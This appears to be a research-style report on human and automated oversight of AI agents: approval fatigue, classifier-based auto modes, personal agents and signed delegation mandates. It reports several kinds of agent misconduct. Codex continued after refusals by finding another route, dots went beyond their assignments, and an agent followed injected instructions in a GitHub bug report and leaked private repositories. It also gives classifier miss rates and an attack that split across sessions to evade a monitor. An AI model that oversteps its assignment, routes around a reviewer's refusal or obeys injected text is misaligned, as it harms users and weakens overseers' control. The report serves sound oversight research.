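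Growing trust is only one possible cause of the rise in auto-approval. Claude Code started new users in Manual mode, so some may have changed a setting they never wanted. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. The Claude Code figures also leave out unattended runs, which are the closest to a standing instruction.

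### Less supervision or a different kind

These figures could mean that users give up control as they get used to the agent. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users watch the agent and interrupt when something goes wrong, instead of approving its actions in advance.

The higher interruption rate supports Anthropic's reading less than it appears to, because it doesn't count commands refused at the approval prompt. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it there, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent).

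Other evidence suggests that users mostly decide what to do and let the agent decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made roughly 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. People who knew more about the subject let Claude do more at a time, with each prompt from an expert leading to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

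Users seem to check an agent's work afterwards more often than they interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time, but they corrected or rejected the agent's work after about 46 per cent of prompts. Checking afterwards suits software because a developer can test code and restore an earlier version. It would help a shop owner much less if the agent running the shop had already signed a lease.

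Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on oversight, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt or redirect agents and 40.2 per cent said they let agents run with little monitoring. These figures total more than 100 per cent, so some people must do both. People were more attentive when a task was risky or important, and less attentive when they faced a deadline. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some code described shipping it unread once it passed a test.

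There is good evidence that users give up approving each step and that many still correct the result, but only poor evidence on whether they would stop a harmful action in time. To find out, researchers could follow the same users before and after they turn on auto-approval and count refusals and interruptions together per hundred actions. They could also plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in auto-approved sessions and record how many users stop it before it finishes. If users had only switched from approving steps to interrupting the agent, they would catch about as many harmful actions as they did before auto-approval.

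### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A careful reader would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and changed the text of one approval prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not risking their own work, so people may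 be more careful with code they care about. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts.

People paid much closer attention in an independent experiment with easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60 per cent of the seven. They had only 18 requests to read, in plain language, and more than a third needed closer scrutiny, whereas a programmer may see hundreds of technical commands in a day, hardly any of them dangerous.

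Yan had another group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", but for 114 of 140 rules they chose "ask", which left the decision until later instead of setting a firm limit. When the agent then asked about actions beyond its tasks, they approved two-thirds of them. They blocked only about 40 per cent of such actions overall, but felt no less in control than the others. Some approvals were probably sensible, as many people would welcome the agent calling the airport to confirm their flight.

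Coding-agent users also loosen limits in ways that outlast a single approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of OpenAI's Codex switch to Full Access, which removes the restrictions on the user's machine, while others write very broad rules. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python", which can run almost anything. One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with no restrictions. Claude Code showed a similar pattern in June 2026, when a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

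Some of these users lose files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved approval prompts that did not explain what a command would do. The reports don't show how often automatic approval causes damage, because they don't count the sessions in which it caused none.

Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because users may be tired or facing a deadline. In their survey, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. The same warning applies to the learnt rules in Skyfall's Steve.

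### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model, a classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a research preview on 24 March 2026.

Most routine actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically allows file reads and edits inside the project, but it suspends users' broadest permission rules, including those that allow any Python script. The classifier judges the remaining actions in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model reasons about it in more detail. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude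 Code turns back to the user.

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in its original tests:

| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an overeager action (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an attempt to leak data (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning therefore prevents most needless blocks but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

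Later tests gave very different results. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which auto mode missed as many as 81 per cent, and over a third of actions never reached the classifier. How well it works depends heavily on the kind of action, so users can't assume the 89 per cent applies to their own work.

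On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, auto mode later became the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Users can switch back to Manual mode, and administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. The change tightens limits for users who had bypassed all checks but loosens them for those who read every request, who Anthropic acknowledges are arguably worse protected as a result.

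Manual approval also limits how long an agent can work, though nobody set that limit deliberately, because an agent that needs permission has to stop while its user is asleep. Auto mode removes that limit. OpenAI has a similar system, Auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues describe an example from the company's own use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewing agent refused seven of those. Codex found another way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask a human after the other three. A user would have had to answer about once every 14 actions under manual approval, but only about once every 3,300 with Auto-review. That makes it practical to leave an agent running overnight, but neither system's classifier decides when the work should end.

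Claude's clarifying questions used to provide another opportunity to stop, and Anthropic called them an important kind of oversight in its February study. Auto mode now encourages Claude to continue without asking unless the user's instructions rely on its asking, so the user has fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose an agent takes N actions, each with probability p of causing a loss L. Reading a request costs the user c, and the user catches a harmful action with probability d. Approving everything costs N × c and averts an expected loss of N × p × d × L. It is worthwhile only if

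p × d × L > c

Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. If a developer's time costs $90 an hour, reviewing each request costs 20 cents. Suppose each harmful action destroys $500 worth of work and the developer catches 60 per cent of such actions. Approval then saves more than it costs only if more than one action in 1,500 is harmful.

| Harmful actions | Cost of 1,000 approvals | Expected loss averted |
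|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | $200 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,500 | $200 | $200 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $200 | $60 |

As agents improve, the probability p that an action is harmful falls, and a rational user stops approving each action. Fatigue makes this happen sooner by reducing d, the share of harmful actions the user catches. If the user catches only 5 per cent, 1,000 approvals prevent $125 of harm even when one action in 200 is harmful. If the user clicks without reading, at one second per click, 1,000 approvals still cost $25 of the user's time. That is more than the $5 of harm they would prevent if one action in 5,000 were harmful.

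This calculation goes wrong when a rare action can cause a much larger loss. Suppose one action in 100,000 deletes a company's production database, which costs the company $500,000. That adds $5,000 to the expected loss from 1,000 actions, and a developer who catches 60 per cent of such deletions reduces the expected loss by $3,000, at a cost of $200. Yet someone who has approved 10,000 actions has about a 90 per cent chance of never having seen such a deletion. From that experience, they could conclude that the approvals had achieved nothing.

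Users might learn only slowly about the serious damage agents can do, because it is rare. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' data. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's actions. In 90.5 per cent of these, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, or one for every 1,870 sessions. At that rate, about two-thirds of users would reach 750 sessions without experiencing such damage. In Anthropic's data, users with that much experience ran over 40 per cent of their sessions on full auto-approval.

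Users who stop checking a coding agent because little has gone wrong may be overlooking the effect of their own checking. Tang and colleagues found that more than 91 per cent of the visible fixes came only after the developer objected, and they warn that the low rate of damage depends on this continuous review.

The user's calculation also leaves out losses to other people. If the developer in the example bears only $50 of each $500 loss, approval is worthwhile to them only if at least one action in 150 is harmful, whereas counting everyone's losses, it is worthwhile if at least one in 1,500 is.

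### Whether to require approval of every action

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a human to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather they ask whether humans can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, but the experiments with testers support its point about approvals, since a person who refuses only one dangerous command in twenty adds little protection.

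Monitoring, however, is a poor substitute for approval when an action takes effect at once. A user can interrupt an agent halfway through rewriting a program but can't recall an email it has sent to a customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its wider sample were irreversible. A user who approved only those would read eight requests in every 1,000, at a cost of $1.60 instead of $200, and would have much less reason to approve them without reading.

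People also seem to pay more attention when the question is worth answering. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of requests for individual permissions but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably concern design, not safety, but they show that the same users will read and refuse a proposal when it covers a whole piece of work.

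## Personal agents that act without being asked

A coding agent usually starts work when a programmer gives it a task. A personal agent has standing instructions from its owner, so it can also start by itself, for instance when a bill goes up or an email arrives. Three such products reached ordinary people in 2026. OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computers, Dots are assistants inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Muse comes from Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram.

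OpenAI's earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn, was closer to a bounded service. OpenAI told users that tasks usually took five to 30 minutes. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford, who worked on the product, said that users started every task, but that future agents should act "without you having to even ask".

Public interest in OpenClaw peaked in March 2026, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026). Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September. On 21 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Individuals could at first use them only on the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, but on 2 December OpenAI extended them to the $20 Plus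 plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people used them.

Meta's figure counts accounts, so it includes people who tried Muse once and never gave it a standing instruction.

### What wakes the agent

OpenClaw can respond to a timer (the Friday report described earlier), an event (the new file of bank transactions) or a message. The owner messages it through an ordinary service such as WhatsApp or Telegram. By default, the owner must approve an unknown sender before OpenClaw acts on that sender's messages.

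Meta's personal agent, Muse, starts from a goal, which can be as small as booking a trip or as large as setting up a new business. Muse helps the user make a plan and then "advances the work on its own", according to Meta's launch post, quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). Users can send further messages through the Muse app or WhatsApp.

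A dot can take on a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill for a price rise, but it also looks for work the user hasn't asked for. Techkoll's *Dots har kommit till Sverige* (2026), an AI-written article that an editor checks, retells OpenAI's example of a car insurance renewal sitting unread in the user's inbox. The dot notices that the price has gone up, finds out why, compares other insurers' offers and tells the user. Nobody told it to watch the insurance, but the user gave it enough authority to find the task by connecting the mailbox.

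OpenAI limits this self-started work to reading. According to Techkoll, the dot cannot send a message or change anything until it moves to an ordinary task, where the usual checks and the user's instructions apply. This limit is useful for an open-ended instruction because the dot can look for work indefinitely without acting on everything it finds. But it does not protect privacy, because the mailbox also contains messages from people who never agreed to let an AI agent read them, and disconnecting the mailbox later does not undo what the dot has already read.

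A product can create a standing task for its user. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, which covers a simpler feature than Dots, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance service may set up a weekly update. The user then has to pause or delete the task to stop it.

### Which accounts the agent can use

A new dot has its own computer in the cloud but no access to the user's apps. In *OpenAI's Dots*, the technology writer Voorhees (2026) recounts that his dot, which he named Puck, asked for each tool when a task first needed it. These requests let him "get comfortable with expanding what I let Puck do". More than 4,000 app connections are available, according to Digital Matters' *How to Set Up a ChatGPT Dot* (2026).

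Asking for access when a task needs it gives the user a concrete reason to judge. But the connection may last for months after a task that took an hour. A person who sensibly approves access to email in October, a calendar in November and a shop account in December has given the dot a combination of powers they never considered together.

At first, dots could not use the accounts a person was already signed in to in their own browser. oaoage's *dots* (2026) reports that since 2 December a dot has been able, with the user's approval, to sign in to websites using passwords stored in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager.

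Muse also runs on a separate virtual machine, which holds both the agent and the user's data. It can send emails and make payments through other apps, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps* (2026).

OpenClaw's tools run directly on the owner's computer in the main session unless the owner sets up a sandbox. A new dot, by contrast, has no access to a personal computer until its owner grants it.

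Other companies also limit what agents can do. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November. A dot's owner cannot remove United's restrictions by changing a setting. OpenAI has published a guide that encourages businesses to give agents access.

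### Which actions need confirmation

OpenAI asks for the strictest confirmation when a dot spends money. It introduced ChatGPT Wallet for US Pro users on 13 November and extended it to US Plus users in December. The Wallet shows the user the items and the total, and the user chooses a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID. The Wallet then charges the card through a payment token, a substitute for the card number, so the dot can shop without the card's details.

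Users have more say over other actions. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells them, "You choose what it can do on its own". They can write Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users can therefore waive some confirmations in advance, but not the one for each Wallet purchase.

The separate check has many oversteps to catch. Techkoll reports that in OpenAI's own tests, 19.7 per cent of runs were flagged because the dot had gone beyond its assignment after receiving many tasks in a row. An agent with standing instructions works in much the same way, moving from one task to the next for weeks. The percentage doesn't show how serious the oversteps were or how many would have reached a real user's accounts.

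According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), Muse goes ahead with a plan once the user has authorised it, and a second agent, Sentinel, helps prevent it from doing anything online that the user has not approved. The protection depends on how much a single authorisation covers, which neither Schenck nor Ortutay specifies. If a user approves "set up a business selling candles" and Muse treats that as consent to every step, Sentinel could correctly allow a website subscription, 200 emails to shops and a bulk order of wax. If each payment and message needs its own approval, Muse would have to ask the user hundreds of times to carry out the same plan.

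OpenClaw's owner can require approval for commands, but also controls the settings, the computer and the source code, and so can remove any confirmation.

### Whether a standing instruction expires

A user can pause a dot at any time. Since December, a screen has also listed what the dot is watching and working on, and the user can delete tasks there. Both controls work only if the user remembers to look. OpenAI describes no general end date for a dot's goals, and Ortutay's account of Muse mentions none either, even for goals that last a year or more.

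ChatGPT's scheduled tasks have more limits, though most do not concern duration. Users can set a recurring task to "Never end". A monitoring task stops when it meets an end condition, if the user has defined one. OpenAI may also pause inactive tasks automatically, but it does not define "inactive".

The firm limits apply to the number and frequency of tasks. A Plus user can have five active tasks, each running at most once an hour, which allows 120 scheduled runs a day. Tasks that respond to events, such as a new email, can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day, or 21,600 times over 30 days, and the allowance continues the next month. In Claude Code, tasks in a session expire after seven days, which does more to end a forgotten instruction than these limits do.

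OpenClaw version 2.0 introduced a different kind of expiry, in which one-time approvals lapse when an automation's behaviour changes, according to TechSpot. Suppose an owner approves an automation that sends a weekly sales report to one colleague. If it later starts sending the report to customers as well, the old approval should no longer cover it. However, the original report could continue for years, even after the colleague had left the company. An end date would stop it, so an owner has reason to want both safeguards.

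Stopping an agent immediately is a separate problem. In February 2026, OpenClaw expanded the list of messages that its software treats as an order to stop, adding "please stop", "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and equivalents in languages including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The phrase has to be the whole message, so the model would have to interpret "please stop emailing suppliers" like any other instruction.

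### How OpenClaw became stricter

OpenClaw began as a tool for one person who trusted it with their own machine. That design made it useful quickly, because the agent could work with whatever was already on the machine, but it suited organisations badly. In May 2026, a team at the United Nations University wrote that OpenClaw had no authentication, so it could not check who was using it. The team built its own sign-in system and ran each copy inside a hardened container, a kind of sandbox.

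OpenClaw's developers had already begun to tighten parts of the software. In March, they changed how it runs commands on connected devices and how it handles dangerous code found when add-ons are installed. They listed both as "breaking" changes, which can stop existing set-ups from working.

Version 2.0 followed on 30 August with stronger sandboxing, approval controls, an audit trail and role-based permissions, which give people different powers according to their job. An administrator can let a colleague read an agent's session, suggest changes, prepare drafts or take part fully. Someone with limited access can ask for administrator rights, but an administrator has to agree. Version 2.0 also hides passwords and access keys from the chat history and from the model, so an attacker cannot get them by prompting the model.

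In *OpenClaw 2.0*, Bangkila quotes the project's community manager, Hannes Rudolph, who said the team wanted to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, and that the work spread through the rest of the software. The team had not set out to make a security release. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, also said his own developers had moved from separate agents on their laptops to a shared one. Sharing an agent requires rules about who may instruct it, see its files and approve its actions, most of which a person working alone does not need.

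Security worries also played a part. Franzen writes that concerns about security and isolation helped inspire a rival, NanoClaw, which gave OpenClaw a commercial reason to respond. The changes in March also came well before the new version. But the strongest evidence suggests that organisations, including OpenClaw's own team, were the main cause. TechSpot reports that the sandbox remains off by default, and the developers would probably have switched it on for everyone if fear of damage to individual owners had been decisive.

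There is little sign that individual users asked for tighter limits. TechSpot suggests that by the time the limits arrived, most people had switched to agents inside apps they already paid for. The owners who stayed chose software that gives them control over their hardware, model and data, so they may be less willing than others to accept restrictions.

### Limits that depend on a default

A default setting applies until somebody changes it, so a cautious one can protect many people who never think about it. If only 5 per cent of Muse's first 10 million users ever changed a particular limit, the other 9.5 million would keep the one Meta had chosen. OpenClaw's sandbox, by contrast, is off by default, so owners who never open the settings don't get its protection.

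Such a limit also lasts only as long as the maker keeps it. In October, Dots were off by default for organisations on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan. From 18 November, seven weeks after the launch, they were on unless an administrator opted out.

Anthropic handled a similar change differently for people who had made a choice. When it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it kept any default that a user or organisation had set, unless the user accepted a one-time offer to switch. It moved users who had never changed the setting from Manual to auto mode, so someone who likes a default has good reason to select it explicitly.

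Makers can also loosen a limit on resources by not charging for extra usage. OpenAI has temporarily raised usage allowances for Dots, and Enterprise customers pay nothing extra until 14 January 2027, according to oaoage. Until then, a forgotten task costs the customer almost nothing, so no bill prompts anyone to delete it. Once charging begins, monthly statements may lead customers to review old instructions more often than safety notices do.

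Competition has widened what these agents can do. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents Dots as a challenge to Muse, which had appeared three weeks earlier and could already make payments. Dots could make payments within seven weeks of launch and use stored passwords less than three weeks after that. But OpenAI still required a person to approve each purchase, so competition with Muse did not remove every limit. Ortiz reports that better efficiency also helped bring Dots to the cheaper plan, and OpenAI might have added payments without any competitor.

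The evidence on users is much thinner than for coding agents, where logs show approvals turning into a habit. Voorhees describes a few days with one dot. Neither his description nor Meta's count of accounts shows how many people write their own rules, how often they refuse a request, or how many standing tasks run for months unseen. To learn more, OpenAI or Meta could randomly assign half of new users a default under which tasks expire after 30 days, and the other half a default under which tasks never expire. The company could then record how many people renewed expiring tasks and whether they looked at the results first.

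Steele quotes OpenAI's plan to let users stop approving each purchase and instead "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, type of purchase or time. This could leave some users better protected than they are now. A person who approves forty $25 purchases one at a time spends $1,000 with no limit on the total, whereas a $300 monthly limit would stop the agent after twelve. The limit would protect users less if they could raise it as easily as they approve another purchase.

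## Signed mandates, expiring credentials and spending caps

OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases within limits. This requires a record of what the user has allowed and a program, separate from the model, that checks each purchase against it. Google and several researchers have designed systems that work this way, using scoped credentials (digital keys that permit only listed actions and usually expire) and spending caps enforced outside the model.

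Many agents still work without such protection. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to outside tools. Of these, 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, the usual standard for giving an application limited access to an account. Anyone who copies a fixed key can use it from any machine for everything it permits. The paper also describes a 2025 incident in which an attacker hid instructions in a public bug report on GitHub, a code-hosting site. An agent read them and published the contents of its user's private projects, which it could access because a single token covered every project the user could reach.

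### Limits on tasks and limits on resources

South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which specifies what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which specifies the data, accounts and tools it may use. "Draft a financial report" is a task limit, and read-only access to one folder of financial records is a resource limit.

Task limits are easy to write in ordinary language. A user can tell an agent to summarise public documents without revealing confidential figures, but the limit then depends on which figures the model classes as confidential. South and colleagues consider such limits too unreliable to use alone, because they have the usual weaknesses of prompt instructions. Ordinary software can enforce a resource limit, because it only has to check whether a folder is on the permitted list.

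One recommendation is to use resource limits as the foundation and treat task instructions as additional guidance. This works less well for an open-ended mandate. An agent that runs a shop, for example, needs email, a bank account and the suppliers' websites, and with these it can do many things its owner never considered.

To make the rules easier to write, South and colleagues suggest that a model translate the user's words into a formal list of rules, which the user corrects and approves before ordinary software enforces it. In their example, the user allows access to a project's folders except the financial ones, and the model writes a rule forbidding the folder "financials2023". That rule would miss a 2024 financial folder added to the project later. South and colleagues acknowledge that instructions can go out of date in this way, and that users may overlook errors in a long list.

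A list on the user's computer does not bind another company's website, so they also propose a delegation token. The user logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, registers the agent there and signs a token that names both the user and the agent. The token can state the agent's limits and should include an expiry time or an address where a website can check whether the user has revoked it. A travel site could then refuse a booking that exceeds the limits, without relying on the model to follow them.

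The token builds on OAuth, which lets an application keep its access while the user is offline. A standing instruction needs this, but it also means that the agent's access does not end when the user goes offline.

### A purchase with the user present

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in something the agent reads. It therefore treats every model and agent as a potential attacker.

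In AP2, a "mandate" is a signed digital record of what the user has authorised, often for a single purchase. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment, including the credential provider, which supplies the card details or a substitute for them.

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps when the user is there to approve the purchase:

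1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model.
3. The user reads the details there and confirms with a check such as a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates with the user's key.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
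5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout, and the agent receives signed receipts.

The mandates are tied to the merchant's checkout by a hash, a short code computed from the checkout's contents. If anyone changes an item or the price after the user has signed, the code no longer matches and the merchant must refuse the sale. An agent under an attacker's influence could still recommend bad shoes, but it could not charge the user for a different pair from the one shown on the screen.

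### A purchase while the user is away

A user who won't be present for a purchase can sign open mandates, which set conditions but leave the final purchase unspecified. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 and two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The agent repeats the task back, and the user confirms it on the trusted surface before leaving.

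An open mandate names the agent's own key, so a thief who copies only the mandate can't use it. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it fills in closed mandates for that purchase, signs them with its key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the signatures and the hash, then confirms that the user allowed this merchant and these items. The credential provider checks the conditions on the payment. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, anyone who finds a condition they don't recognise must treat it as unmet. A merchant who can't tell whether the purchase meets the conditions can ask the user to come back and approve it.

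AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a user can set on payments, including the maximum amount, the permitted payees and cards, and the earliest and latest dates. In its sample, the user allows up to $200 at one shop for one hour, and the agent uses the mandate 13 seconds later to pay $199.

Even a formal limit can be ambiguous. The same page defines the maximum in whole cents, but its example gives 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If a user set a limit of 10050 cents and a merchant's program read the number as dollars, the agent could spend a hundred times what the user intended.

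For repeat purchases, the user can choose a frequency, from daily to annually or on demand, and can optionally set a maximum number of purchases and a total budget. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but does not require an expiry. A user could therefore allow $500 a week with no end date, no maximum number of purchases and no total budget. The recommendation is also hard to apply to a standing instruction such as "keep the shop stocked", because the task never finishes.

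An agent could also try to use one open mandate at two shops at once. AP2 forbids it to present the mandate again unless the earlier attempt has been rejected. Since a compromised model might ignore this rule, AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. Credential providers may also reject overlapping uses, but they don't have to.

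### Mandates for every tool

AP2 covers purchases, but an agent that runs a shop also sends emails, changes prices and sets work schedules. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes signed mandates for any tool an agent can use. Each has eight parts:

M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)

Here id is a unique identifier, P is the principal and A is the agent. Σ lists what the agent may do, and Γ sets conditions such as the time of day. V is the period in which the mandate is valid. D says whether the agent may pass on its authority, and σ_P is the principal's signature over everything else. Each entry in Σ is a grant with four parts:

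g = (τ, Π, κ, q)

The grant names a tool τ, restricts the details of each call with Π, assigns the call to a class κ and may set a quota q. An "auto" call runs immediately and a "confirm" call waits for a human. A "forbid" call never runs, but the attempt appears in the log. A shop owner might write these grants:

| Tool | Limits on each call | Class | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | Six named suppliers, up to $100 | Auto | $500 a week |
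| Email a customer | Customers with an existing order | Auto | 20 a day |
| Order from a new supplier | Up to $300 | Confirm | Two a week |
| Sign a lease | None needed | Forbid | None needed |

A proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, enforces the mandate. The tools accept calls only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. The proxy checks the signature, the dates, the conditions, the details of the call and the quota, and blocks any call that no grant covers. It doesn't use a language model to decide, so an attacker can't get an exception by writing a persuasive prompt.

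When a call needs confirmation, the human sees the relevant clause of the mandate next to the proposed action. The principal can cancel the mandate with a signed notice. If the proxy's list of cancellations is too old, it refuses all calls. The principal can also approve an action after it has been refused, and the log then keeps both the refusal and the approval.

Racioppi is still building the system and reports no test results. He plans to measure how much delay the proxy adds, whether the log misses any calls, how long people take to answer confirmation requests and how often they abandon them. Racioppi acknowledges that if people bypass the confirmations, the oversight exists "in name only". Experience with coding agents suggests this is a serious risk if an owner requires confirmation for many routine calls.

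### Authority that shrinks along a chain

An orchestrator often passes part of its authority to subservices. Racioppi requires each sub-mandate to stay within the original grants and dates and keep all the original conditions, so a call that needed confirmation still needs it when a subservice makes the call.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds a delegation budget with six ceilings, on the number of handovers, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the combination of actions from different domains, and the cost of computing. Software outside the model sets the ceilings when a session starts. At each handover they can stay the same or fall, but not rise.

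The ceiling on damage, which Muruaga calls the blast radius, works as follows. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the harm an agent could do with it. An agent can reach resource r only if

blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed

where β_max is the agent's ceiling and β_consumed is what the chain has already used. Suppose an orchestrator has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.4, so it can reach resources with scores up to 0.6. It creates a subservice with a ceiling of 0.8. If the subservice started from zero, it could reach resources with scores up to 0.8, which are out of the orchestrator's own reach. Muruaga therefore has it inherit the 0.4 already used, which leaves 0.4. With this rule, Muruaga proves that no agent in a chain can reach more than the agent above it.

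The system also forbids certain combinations of actions. An agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send email outside the company, but once it has read the files, the system can block it from sending such email.

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks. The test used 609 pairs of tasks and attacks. It inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate step, so that the results would not depend on whether a particular model fell for the attack.

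| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

These results depend on someone listing the right combinations. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, a complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but almost 40 per cent succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair. Of 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, 60.4 per cent succeeded even with the complete list. These needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take, and Muruaga's system does not check details such as the recipient of a payment. Racioppi's limits on each call could stop some of these attacks.

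The protection also made the agents less useful. Their completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused all such actions. These losses give an owner a reason to loosen the rules. Delay is a much weaker reason, because 99 per cent of the checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle computer.

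Muruaga also ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, and the system made the expected decision in all of them. It blocked 23 of 24 further attacks. Muruaga designed both the system and these tests, and every benchmark was a simulation.

The one attack that got through read the data in one session and sent it out in another. The system keeps its history only within a session, so it could not connect the two actions. This matters little for a task that ends within one session, but an agent that runs a shop may work through hundreds. If each session begins with a new budget, the six ceilings do not limit the total across sessions.

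### Five subservices and one budget

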